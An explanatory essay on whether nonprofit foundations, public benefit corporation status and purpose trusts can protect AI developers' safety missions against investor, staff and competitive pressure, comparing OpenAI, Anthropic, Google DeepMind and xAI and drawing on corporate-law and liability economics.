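# Can nonprofit governance keep an AI developer's safety mission under for-profit pressure?

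## What nonprofit control of an AI company is

Nonprofit governance of a company means that the power to run it lies with a body, such as a charity, foundation or trust, that has a stated purpose and no owners entitled to its profits. Foundations have controlled some European companies for generations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The arrangement is recent among developers of advanced AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit still heads it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a trust with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors.

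The founders of both companies thought the profit motive was a poor safeguard against the technology's dangers, which range from criminal misuse to systems that escape human control. Reducing those dangers tends to cost money because it requires more testing, slower releases and sometimes withholding a finished product. Building the systems costs far more, and most of that money comes from investors who expect a return. Lawyers, economists and some of the companies' former employees disagree about whether a nonprofit or a trust can keep insisting on safety under those conditions.

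*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms usually invest in an ordinary startup. Because the investment is risky, they insist on seats on the board. They also take preferred shares, which often bring a veto over major decisions. These firms often end up with most of the votes, so the board that hires and fires the chief executive, approves the budget and decides whether to sell the company answers in practice to its investors.

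### Why anyone would trust a nonprofit

A nonprofit can charge for its services, pay competitive salaries, own a business and earn a surplus. But the law does not allow the people who run or fund it to take the surplus for themselves; the money has to serve the organisation's purpose. Lawyers call this rule the nondistribution constraint, and it is why a nonprofit corporation has directors but no shareholders.

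In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed the contract failure theory of why nonprofits exist. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 2025 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, still calls it the leading economic theory on the question. A donor who pays $100 for food in a distant famine never sees the food, and the family of a nursing-home patient cannot watch the staff at night. In both cases the provider can deliver less than it promised without anyone noticing. If skimping saves $40 out of each $100, the owners of a for-profit firm can keep the $40, but nobody at a nonprofit may. The nonprofit's managers therefore have less to gain from skimping, which gives buyers and donors who know this a reason to prefer it even when they cannot check what it delivers.

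Part of this applies to AI, since outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer has tested a model thoroughly or has only announced that it did. But Hansmann's donor chooses where the $100 goes, while many of the people a dangerous AI system might harm aren't its developer's customers and can't take their business elsewhere. Another problem is that in a company like OpenAI, the constraint binds only the nonprofit at the top. Investors and employees hold equity in the business underneath, so they do gain if the company saves money on safety.

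Critics also dispute the theory as an account of nonprofits in general. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the *American Business Law Journal*, finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would each gain by cheating. That comparison might mislead because a nonprofit manager with little to gain from cutting corners may also have little to lose, since no owner is monitoring the value of the organization's reputation.

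### Control without ownership

A share in a company normally carries economic rights, meaning a claim on the profits, and control rights, above all a vote on who sits on the board. A company's charter can separate the two.

Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares, of which a foundation holds 26 and investors and staff hold 74. If each share has one vote, the investors and staff can fill every seat on the board. Now suppose the charter creates one extra share that pays no dividend but carries the sole right to appoint and dismiss directors. If the foundation holds that share, it picks the whole board. Profits are still divided according to ordinary shares, so when the company pays out $1 billion, the foundation receives $260 million and the investors and staff receive $740 million.

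Suppose next that this board holds back a model it considers dangerous, and the delay costs $200 million in profit. Investors and staff, who had no vote on the decision, bear $148 million of that. The foundation bears the other $52 million, which it could have spent on its charitable work, so the controlling body also has a reason to care about profit.

OpenAI has roughly followed this pattern since October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), which announced the new structure, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, valued the nonprofit's holding at about $130 billion and presented it as an advantage that the holding grows as the company succeeds. Anthropic went further in separating the two kinds of right. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, the trust's special stock elects a majority of the directors and has no economic rights. In the example above,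 the trust itself would lose no money from the delay.

Mission guardians are people, such as these trustees or OpenAI's nonprofit directors, whom investors do not choose and who may override investors for the sake of the mission. Their power over the board does not give them control of everything stockholders decide. At Anthropic, for instance, a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

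### Duties, and who can go to court

Mission guardians and ordinary directors both owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for a given person or purpose and not for private gain. For corporate directors, these are the duty of care, which requires informed decisions, and the duty of loyalty, which forbids self-dealing. The organization's legal form determines whom directors must serve and who may sue them if they fail.

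In an ordinary corporation, the directors serve the shareholders, who can vote them out or sue them. A nonprofit has no shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes. Typically, only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have therefore played a large part in OpenAI's history. Former employees and several charities petitioned them to use their authority to stop the company's planned restructuring, Fortune (2025) reported.

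A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It can pay dividends to its stockholders like any other company. Delaware, under whose law both Anthropic and OpenAI's business operate, has offered the form since 1 August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of an online legal casebook. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018) requires the board to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

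The statute does not set weights for the three interests. A board could balance them by spending three more months testing a model, at the stockholders' expense, or by releasing the model at once on the same evidence. Delaware courts will normally leave either decision alone because, under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

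Members of the public cannot sue over the balance. The same section of the code provides that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A further section, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, reserves such lawsuits for stockholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Plaintiffs in a private company worth $100 billion would need a stake of $2 billion, a thousand times what they would need if it were listed. Anthropic's public debut, the subject of The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), therefore increased the number of people who could sue. They are all stockholders, though, and more of them would probably complain of too little profit than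 of too little caution.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that scholars doubt the form can hold directors to account if they favor stockholders at everyone else's expense. Some consider it nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of an ordinary corporation who choose to consider other people's interests. It may be slightly more useful than that, since a director who wants to put safety first has a stronger legal position when the charter names safety as a goal. Still, the form allows directors to put safety first without requiring them to.

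Owners can also abandon a company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Elon Musk set up his AI company xAI as a Nevada PBC in 2023. The company dropped that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then in litigation with OpenAI, which he accused of betraying its nonprofit mission. The change attracted so little notice that Fortune still listed xAI as a PBC about a year later. PBC status by itself is thus a weak mission lock, a legal device meant to stop owners or managers from dropping a company's stated purpose.

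Anthropic added a purpose trust to the PBC form. In a typical trust, a trustee manages property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee neglects them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) allows a trust for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment". The trust's terms can appoint someone to enforce it, and a court appoints someone if they don't.

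Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), describe how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the sitting trustees choose later ones for one-year terms after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Only the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough may enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this curious, with reason. Stockholders might well sue trustees whose disloyalty harms the company, but it is hard to imagine them suing trustees who approve a profitable but unsafe plan, which is the failure the trust exists to prevent.

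### How the main developers compare

OpenAI has had three legal structures. For its first years it was a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it needed more capital than donations could supply, so it set up for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. Employees moved into the subsidiaries and received equity too. Investors accepted a cap on their returns of up to 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. A partnership agreement gave the charitable purpose priority over profit, and OpenAI advised investors on its website to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI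 Foundation.

Two other large developers, Google DeepMind and xAI, have no controlling nonprofit or trust. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, classes as a traditional for-profit corporation. xAI belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which bought it in a deal reported in February 2026 (Tamsut, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). Before going public, SpaceX warned investors in its *Form S-1* (2026) that Musk would be able to control the election of the entire board.

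| Developer | Legal form | Controlling body | Who appoints the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Nonprofit corporation | Its own board | The sitting directors |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Nonprofit with capped-profit subsidiaries | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's sitting directors |
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | PBC (OpenAI Group) under a nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's board |
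| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust | LTBT, through its majority on the board | The LTBT elects a majority; the founders' company has the deciding vote on the rest |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Alphabet's board | Alphabet's stockholders |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit corporation; a PBC from 2023 to 2024 | Elon Musk | Musk, through his shares |

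The companies' mission statements are much more alike than their legal forms. Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and the one in Anthropic's charter is nearly the same, although DeepMind is a unit of an advertising-funded corporation and a trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Lévesque compares the statements and concludes that legal form hardly matters in the end, because all these companies resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. Judging a claim like that requires knowing what evidence would count against it.

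### When a company has kept its mission

As a workable test, a company has kept its mission if its controlling body has the power to make safety decisions that cost significant money, uses that power when the situation calls for it, and the decisions are not later reversed.

Inexpensive precautions are weak evidence that a company puts safety ahead of profit. A company that cared only about profit would also publish a safety policy and hire a safety team, if only to reassure customers and regulators. Giving up revenue, or letting a competitor reach the market first, is harder to explain that way. It also matters that the controlling body makes the decision. A cautious chief executive may shelve a risky product on his own initiative, but that is little evidence of what the nonprofit or the trust would do under a less cautious successor.

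A controlling body's ability to act depends partly on its legal powers, which can be read in charters and contracts where these are public, and partly on the information it can get. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trustees may request whatever information they reasonably need from the company, but the company may withhold some, such as confidential customer information. A controlling body may also leave its powers unused. In October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats, but one of the four had been empty since a resignation in May, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That left the trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive with the power to break a tie.

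It is hardest to observe whether guardians act when they should. If a board never blocks a release, the company's managers may have been careful enough to make a veto unnecessary, or the board may have stopped checking their decisions. The public record can look the same in both cases for years. Evidence about close calls, such as a launch that went ahead over the objections of the company's own safety staff, helps to tell them apart.

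A decision stands if investors, employees or business partners cannot force its reversal by threatening to withdraw what the company needs from them. A board fails this standard if it reverses a decision because staff are about to leave, but not if it does so because new tests found no problems. The standard does not measure whether the original decision was wise, so a board that blocked a harmless product at great expense would still meet it if the block held.

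## The argument that profit pressure wears safety down

The people guarding a company's mission can have every legal power they need and still give way, because the people they have to refuse supply the company's money, computers and skills. The strongest form of this argument doesn't assume that anyone is greedy or dishonest. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) showed how a company can lose a safeguard that all of its owners want to keep. Hart and Zingales call companies' tendency to drop social commitments under market pressure "amoral drift".

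### The takeover argument

Hart and Zingales were responding to Milton Friedman, who held that companies should make money and leave ethics to individuals and governments. They agree with him about charity, since a company can pay out its profit and let shareholders donate it. They disagree when the same act produces both the profit and the damage, and shareholders can't undo the damage afterwards. Much of AI safety is like this. If a company pays a larger dividend because it skipped some tests, shareholders can't use the money to make a model safe after its release.

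Suppose shares in an AI developer trade at $100 while the company maintains a costly safeguard, and would be worth $120 without it. A bidder who cares only about money offers $110 a share and plans to drop the safeguard. Each shareholder would give up $15 a share to keep it if the decision were theirs alone, and the offer gains them only $10 a share. People tend to vote as if their own vote will decide the outcome, so in a vote the shareholders would all reject the offer.

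But each shareholder decides separately whether to sell, rather than voting on the bid, and has perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether the bidder gets a majority. A safeguard worth $15 to the shareholder therefore counts for only 1.5 cents in the decision, while selling brings a certain gain of $10, so every shareholder sells and the safeguard is lost.

The bidder can add to the pressure by announcing that it will buy out the remaining shareholders at $105 if it wins. Shareholders who expect the bid to succeed would then rather sell now for $110. Those who expect it to fail also gain by selling, because the bidder will pay $110 either way and they can buy back in at $100. A board that foresees this has a reason to drop the safeguard itself before a bidder does.

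There is no matching pressure toward caution. In Hart and Zingales's example, a person might vote for a company to earn $100 without polluting rather than earn $150 and do $60 of damage. The same person wouldn't pay $150 for the polluting company to turn it into a clean one worth $100. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible for harm they choose but hardly at all for harm they fail to prevent. They also try the opposite assumption, that people feel guilt in proportion to the shares they hold. With the same figures, even someone who weighed the damage as heavily as money would need to own more than five-sixths of the company before buying it to stop the pollution was worth the $50 loss.

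Hart and Zingales say the unrestricted takeover market no longer exists in the United States. Delaware law now makes it hard to pay the last shareholders much less than the first. Companies have also adopted "poison pills", defenses that in effect force a hostile bidder to win a vote. A bidder also could not take over OpenAI or Anthropic this way while a foundation or trust picks most of the directors. According to Hart and Zingales, the remaining pressure comes from boards and fund managers who mistakenly believe the law requires them to maximize share value. The example is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to AI companies, but it does explain why owners' good intentions are not enough.

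### What founders can do, and how fast drift runs

The same paper considers how a founder might bind her successors. She could stagger the directors' terms so that nobody can replace the whole board at once, or keep shares with extra votes. She could have the charter require the safe choice, or at least include a mission statement that courts might enforce. She could appoint like-minded directors who choose their own successors, or give a large block of shares to a charitable foundation, as at Carlsberg. She could also require the board to put policy questions to a shareholder vote.

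Hart and Zingales doubt several of these. No charter can foresee every decision, and the business judgment rule would protect most directors who neglected a mission statement. Boards that choose their own successors do well in charities, where the main question is what to fund. In a business, such boards make it harder to remove incompetent managers, and activist investors usually break these boards up. Hart and Zingales favor the shareholder vote, and they call the foundation "an interesting combination" without judging how well it works.

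That list is also the start of the main reply to the pessimists. Drift is a tendency, and the theory doesn't specify how fast it happens. If pressure has a 20% chance of breaking a company's mission in any given year, the mission has about an 11% chance of lasting ten years. If the yearly chance is 5%, the mission has about a 60% chance of lasting that long. A governance design that cut the yearly risk from 20% to 5% would not stop the drift, but it would be well worth having, especially if the most dangerous decisions about AI fall within the next few years. A mission's survival for a few years is weak evidence that its governance works, because even at a 20% yearly risk it has about an even chance of lasting three years.

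Roberto Tallarita, a specialist in corporate governance at Harvard, is more pessimistic. He accepts that a watertight defense against drift may be possible, but wrote in 2023 that "no corporate planner has come up with one" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). That is a demanding standard for a company, though perhaps not for one whose failure could be catastrophic. Tallarita concludes that governments will have to regulate the worst risks, and that better corporate governance can help in the meantime.

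### Superstakeholders

Apart from the shareholder vote, most devices that might protect a mission work by weakening shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic followed this approach and so guarded against the wrong people. The greater threat, it argues, comes from superstakeholders, the staff, partners and suppliers whom a company cannot do without and who also gain from its future profits. A company can carry on when shareholders who are unhappy with the board sell their shares, but it may not survive if the engineers who train its models leave or the supplier of its computers cuts it off.

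Employees and suppliers normally have reasons to prefer caution, because if the company collapsed, employees would lose their jobs and suppliers would go unpaid. Equity gives them a reason to prefer risk. For example, an engineer's company might have to choose between a cautious plan and a bold one that has a one in five chance of ruining it. If she earns only a salary, the bold plan exposes her to that risk and offers her nothing in return. But if she also holds shares that will be worth $1 million under the cautious plan and $3 million if the bold plan succeeds, the bold plan is worth $2.4 million to her on average, and another developer will probably hire her if it fails.

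AI companies depend unusually heavily on such people. Startups rarely have enough cash to pay what scarce experts can demand, and banks are reluctant to lend it, so startups pay in shares, which can become valuable very quickly. In February 2024 OpenAI's employees sold some of theirs at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and the supplier of its computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would leave the company's work "effectively paralyzed".

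The chapter's main evidence is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. According to Matteo Gatti's review in the online law journal Jotwell, Tallarita also draws the lesson that Microsoft could have come close to buying OpenAI, without paying its shareholders, by hiring Altman and his team. A nonprofit that refuses to sell its company still can't easily stop the staff from taking what they know to a company without a mission lock.

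The chapter presents its account of motives in the OpenAI case as speculation. Some employees may have been protecting the value of their shares, while others may have trusted Altman or thought that the board was wrecking the mission it meant to save. Employees can also use their leverage in favor of safety, since researchers who are hard to replace could threaten to leave over an unsafe release. The theory therefore depends on equity usually outweighing such concerns, which the chapter makes plausible but does not test.

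### Why safety is hard to reward

If equity gives staff the wrong incentives, a company might try paying them for safety as well. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom explained the difficulty in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When employees divide their effort between several tasks, and their employer can measure the results of one task well and those of another badly, a strong reward for the first draws effort away from the second. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may raise the pupils' scores but leave them less curious.

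Suppose a manager spends 30 hours a week on a product and 20 looking for dangerous flaws in it. On a fixed salary, she has no financial reason to change the split. The company then adds a bonus based on sales, which are easy to count, and it works out to $100 for each hour she spends on the product. Testing earns no bonus because nobody can count the accidents it prevents, so each hour she moves from testing to the product earns her another $100. The company has not told her to test less, and safety may still be the first priority in its written policy.

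In many cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weakening the reward for the measurable task, sometimes down to a flat salary, or giving the two tasks to different people. An AI developer can separate the tasks by setting up a safety team on different terms. Weakening the reward is harder because the developer's engineers can get equity elsewhere.

The law review chapter considers the other possibility, measuring safety and paying for it. A company could grant staff more shares after three years if it had met its safety goals, and fewer if there had been accidents. Whoever measured safety would then have great influence over everyone's pay, and a board that was itself losing its commitment to safety could set easy goals. The chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Some dangers may also appear only long after the shares have been paid out, though this is less of a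 problem the sooner the dangers arrive.

The chapter also discusses paying staff in cash raised by selling special bonds. The company would owe investors nothing on one type if it met its social goals. Another type would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. Both would make drifting from the mission expensive for the people pushing for it. According to the chapter, the main obstacle is a shortage of buyers, because startups raise money from wealthy individuals and institutions, only some of whom would accept a lower return for a mission.

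The guardians, like the staff, are hard to reward. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that a company can't pay its guardians for benefiting society because the goal is too open-ended. A guardian who resists the investors therefore gets no bonus for being right and has to act out of conviction.

### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Startups typically raise money in stages. A company that has $9 billion in the bank and spends $1 billion a month will run out in nine months. Its board can refuse its investors anything today, but everyone involved knows it will need them again by then. Investors can make the next payment depend on a product launch or a change in the company's structure. They may not have to state a condition if the board can guess what would deter them.

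Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that pressure from an investor can make even guardians whose interests match society's perfectly give in. If they believe that the company would otherwise fail, and that its failure would be bad for the world, giving in may look like the responsible choice. The strength of this pressure depends on how badly the company needs that particular investor. A company with several willing funders can turn down the most demanding one.

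Investors also influence which companies get built. According to Gatti's summary, Tallarita thinks a company whose contracts completely ruled out pursuing profit would attract less capital than rivals that left the matter vague. If so, the companies that can afford to build the most advanced systems will tend to be those whose mission locks have gaps, even if nobody weakens them. Weiss expects unusual structures to put off both funders and talented staff, but accepts that a few elite startups can withstand this. OpenAI and Anthropic are plainly among them, since both have raised billions of dollars with mission guardians in place.

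OpenAI's leaders once accepted much of this argument. In a 2017 interview cited in *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026), Altman said, "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Around 2019 he wanted "some of the benefits of capitalism—but not too much". By May 2025 he was telling employees that OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The three statements fit the theory of drift well, but they also fit a simpler story in which Altman learned how much the research would cost and changed his mind about how to pay for it.

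Suppliers of computing power can pressure a company even if they own none of it. If a developer delays a model and therefore buys $1 billion less computing, a supplier that keeps 30 cents of every dollar in sales loses $300 million, whatever its share of the developer's profits. This is one reason Weiss doubts that capping investors' returns, as OpenAI did in 2019, does much to protect a mission. Large technology companies often invest to sell their own services or to get early access to new technology, and a cap on dividends does not limit those gains. Weiss adds that a cap can make investors less willing to give up money now for a larger payoff later, as many safety measures require.

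Hart and Zingales find that competition can reduce the profit that owners give up by being careful. This complicates the usual claim that careful companies lose to careless ones, so that everyone ends up careless. Suppose a company can sell 100 units, each of which costs $6 to make carelessly or $8 to make safely. At a price of $10, the careless method earns $400 and the safe one $200, so safety costs the owners $200. If rivals push the price down to $7, the careless method earns $100 and the safe one loses $100. Owners who want to avoid the careless method would then do better to close, which costs them the $100 they could have earned.

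That result is of little help to an AI developer, since managers and staff who want their company to survive will resist closing it. The problem is worse with only two competitors, because if the careful company holds back, the careless one may take the whole market and do the damage anyway, possibly more of it. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is then acceptable for the careful company to do the harm itself. Fried and Reiter similarly expect AI companies without guardians to rush to take whatever profitable opportunities companies with guardians give up.

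This form of pressure may be the hardest to resist because it appeals to the mission. A trustee with no interest in money could approve a risky release, believing that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead, and might be right. From the outside, the decision would look the same as one made for profit, which is partly why it is hard to judge steps such as Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause.

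### The chief executive's influence over the board

Guardians who resist outside pressure still have to work with the chief executive, who usually knows far more about the company than they do. Weiss counts this as a weakness separate from any conflict of interest. Outside directors may care more about safety than the founders but be worse at recognizing an unsafe product. They rely on managers for much of their information, and they know that a celebrated founder would be hard to replace.

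The chief executive can also influence who oversees the company. Suppose one director leaves a seven-member board each year. The chief executive cannot choose the replacements, but can persuade the remaining directors to pass over anyone likely to be difficult. After four years, most of the board will be people the chief executive found acceptable, though no rule has changed and each appointment may have looked sensible. Anthropic's trustees, for example, consult the chief executive before choosing new trustees. Such consultation has an innocent purpose, since a board that can't work with management will probably govern badly, but it also gives chief executives a say in who supervises them.

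Tallarita wants AI companies to look for directors with "cognitive distance", meaning people who see the risks differently from the developers. He suspects that both of OpenAI's boards had too little. The one that fired Altman had many AI experts, and its successor drew more on mainstream business. So independence from investors may not be enough if all the directors come from the same circles as the managers.

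Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, see the problem as combining a nonprofit with a business. They think nonprofits protect a mission but struggle to raise capital, ordinary companies grow easily but put the quality of knowledge at risk, and hybrids have the weaknesses of both. In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, they call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic" because these directors usually lack shareholders' support or money of their own. That description seems too strong for a body that can dismiss the whole board. It fits better where the mission's guardians have the right to object but depend on someone else to act.

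### DeepMind's bid for independence

In Hart and Zingales's model, the founder sets the rules while she still owns the whole company. DeepMind's founders tried to set them after selling their London laboratory to Google in 2014. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, later spent three years pressing Google for independence. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion to the effort, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

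In 2021, Hassabis told staff that the talks about a more autonomous corporate structure for DeepMind were over, the technology site Fudzilla reported. He also said that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research. Most of the board's members would be senior Google executives, who answered to the company from which DeepMind had sought more autonomy.

Google already owned and funded DeepMind, so the founders had little to offer in return for a limit on Google's power. Hoffman's pledge was large for a donation but small beside the cost of competing in advanced AI over many years. The case also fits poorly with the theory of superstakeholders, because DeepMind's researchers were about as hard to replace as any in the industry, yet Google kept control. Scarce skills may give researchers less influence when a single owner supplies both the money and the computers.

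In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive for what Google described as an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Three engineers told Fortune that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). Google disputes this, and its spokesperson told Fortune that London remains central and that DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Even if the engineers are right, losing some independence doesn't necessarily make the laboratory less careful.

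A dispute over military work bears more directly on the mission. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026), a post on LessWrong, describes an agreement that lets the US Department of War use Google's models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. According to the post, Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that this would not happen. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to prevent the agreement and resigned after he failed. Such a condition protects a mission only if someone independent of the buyer can enforce it, and DeepMind's leaders had by then worked for Google for more than a decade.

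## The argument that public pressure and long-term risk keep safety on the agenda

A developer that cares only about profit can still have good reasons to be careful, because an accident can drive away its customers, bring lawsuits and new rules, and wipe out the value of its shares. Hart and Zingales's takeover example concerned a safeguard that made a company worth less. But even a bidder who cared only about money would keep a safeguard that prevents losses larger than its cost. If most of the safeguards society needs are of this kind, Google DeepMind and xAI should be about as careful as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a controlling foundation or trust adds little.

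### Customers, staff and rivals

A bank that lets an AI model handle its accounts has a lot to lose if the model leaks data or moves money by mistake. The bank can test the model before signing a contract and switch to another developer if something goes wrong. If it pays $20 million a year, one bad leak could cost the developer that sum every year from then on, and other banks may hear about it. The developer and its customers therefore have nearly the same interest in preventing faults like these.

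Customers' interests diverge from the public's when the harm falls on someone else. A customer who gets good software from a model has no commercial reason to drop it when a criminal uses the same model to write malware. Some customers may even prefer a product with fewer safeguards, since these sometimes block harmless requests.

Developers often claim that safety helps them commercially. Anthropic lists a "race to the top" on safety among its company values and says that the market values safety too. In theory, once one developer adopts a standard, customers, staff and regulators come to expect it, and rivals have to match it. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. But governments were asking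 companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the reason.

Rivals can also weaken a standard. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause fits the same pattern. Publishing a policy is relatively easy, and that practice spread. Promising to stop while others continue could lose a company its place in the market, and no large rival maintained such a commitment for long.

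Researchers who care about safety can put pressure on a company by leaving. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Researchers who leave this way deprive the company of scarce skills and warn outsiders, but they are also no longer there to object to the next risky decision. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by campaigners critical of the company, counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, while several safety and ethics leaders left. OpenAI may have moved some of that work elsewhere, but the resignations evidently didn't force it to keep the teams.

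### How much safety a company will buy

Suppose a developer can spend $2 billion on safeguards that cut the chance of a company-destroying disaster from 1% to 0.5%. If the company is worth $300 billion, the safeguards save it an expected $1.5 billion, which is less than they cost, so it doesn't buy them. A company worth $600 billion would save an expected $3 billion, so it would buy them. If the disaster would do $3 trillion of harm to society as a whole, the safeguards would save an expected $15 billion, and society would be better off if both companies bought them.

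In this example, a company has to be worth at least $400 billion before the safeguards pay for themselves, so the argument from self-interest gets stronger as developers grow. The same safeguards would have saved OpenAI $400 million at its February 2024 valuation of $80 billion, and $2.5 billion at its October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. But even the company worth $600 billion would do much less than society would want. If the safeguards cost $10 billion, it would decline them too, although they would still save society $15 billion.

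The argument works best for harm that the company bears. If a fault would do $1 billion of damage and the developer would have to pay for all of it, the developer gains as much as society does from preventing it. Lawsuits extend this incentive to harm done to people who aren't customers, because a court can make the company pay them too.

A court can't collect more than the company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) concluded that people and companies who could cause more harm than they can pay for take too little care, and also engage in activities they should avoid. A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, since he loses everything either way. Shavell's example of a company in this position is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

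An AI developer could also make the second mistake. If releasing a model would earn $5 billion but carry a 1% chance of the $3 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $30 billion, so the release is bad for society. A company worth $300 billion that counts only its own expected loss of $3 billion would release the model anyway, because it expects to earn more than it loses.

The legal rule matters too. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law demands. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because taking proper care removes the liability altogether. Suppose that lawsuits are the only thing that would ruin the developer, and that a court would accept the $2 billion safeguards as proper care. The expected costs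 in billions of dollars are then:

| Company's worth | Without the safeguards | With them, under strict liability | With them, under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 2 |
| 300 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 600 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Under either rule, the smallest company skips the safeguards and the largest buys them. The one in the middle buys them only under negligence. So liability can make a company careful even when the company is worth less than the harm it could do. But the negligence rule depends on judges knowing what proper care is, and advanced AI has no settled standard. And no one could sue if AI killed everyone, the worst outcome that some developers warn about.

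Insurance could close part of the gap, because an insurer has more money than the company it covers and a reason to check how careful that company is. Shavell found two obstacles. First, if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have to bear himself, so he may well not buy it. Second, insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe it. An insurer can check whether a nuclear plant has a particular safety device but may not be able to tell how well the company trains the plant's operators, and an insured company then has less reason to train them properly.

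The state can deal with the first obstacle by making insurance compulsory. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to make the insured more careful when insurers can observe their level of care, and less careful when they can't. An insurer could probably verify that an AI developer keeps its models' files secure, but it would find it much harder to judge whether a model will deceive its users. No insurer could pay a $3 trillion claim, so compulsory cover would help mainly with mid-sized accidents.

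Investors with broad holdings have a further reason to want caution. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of the developer, which is worth $300 billion, and 1% of every other company. Suppose also that a disaster would wipe out the developer and cost the other companies $1 trillion, and that $2 billion of safeguards would cut the chance of this by half a percentage point. The fund's share of the safeguards would cost $20 million and save it an expected $65 million, because its share of the possible losses is $13 billion. The fund should therefore favor safeguards that the company would reject. For a founder whose whole fortune is a tenth of the developer, the same safeguards would cost $200 million and save an expected $150 million.

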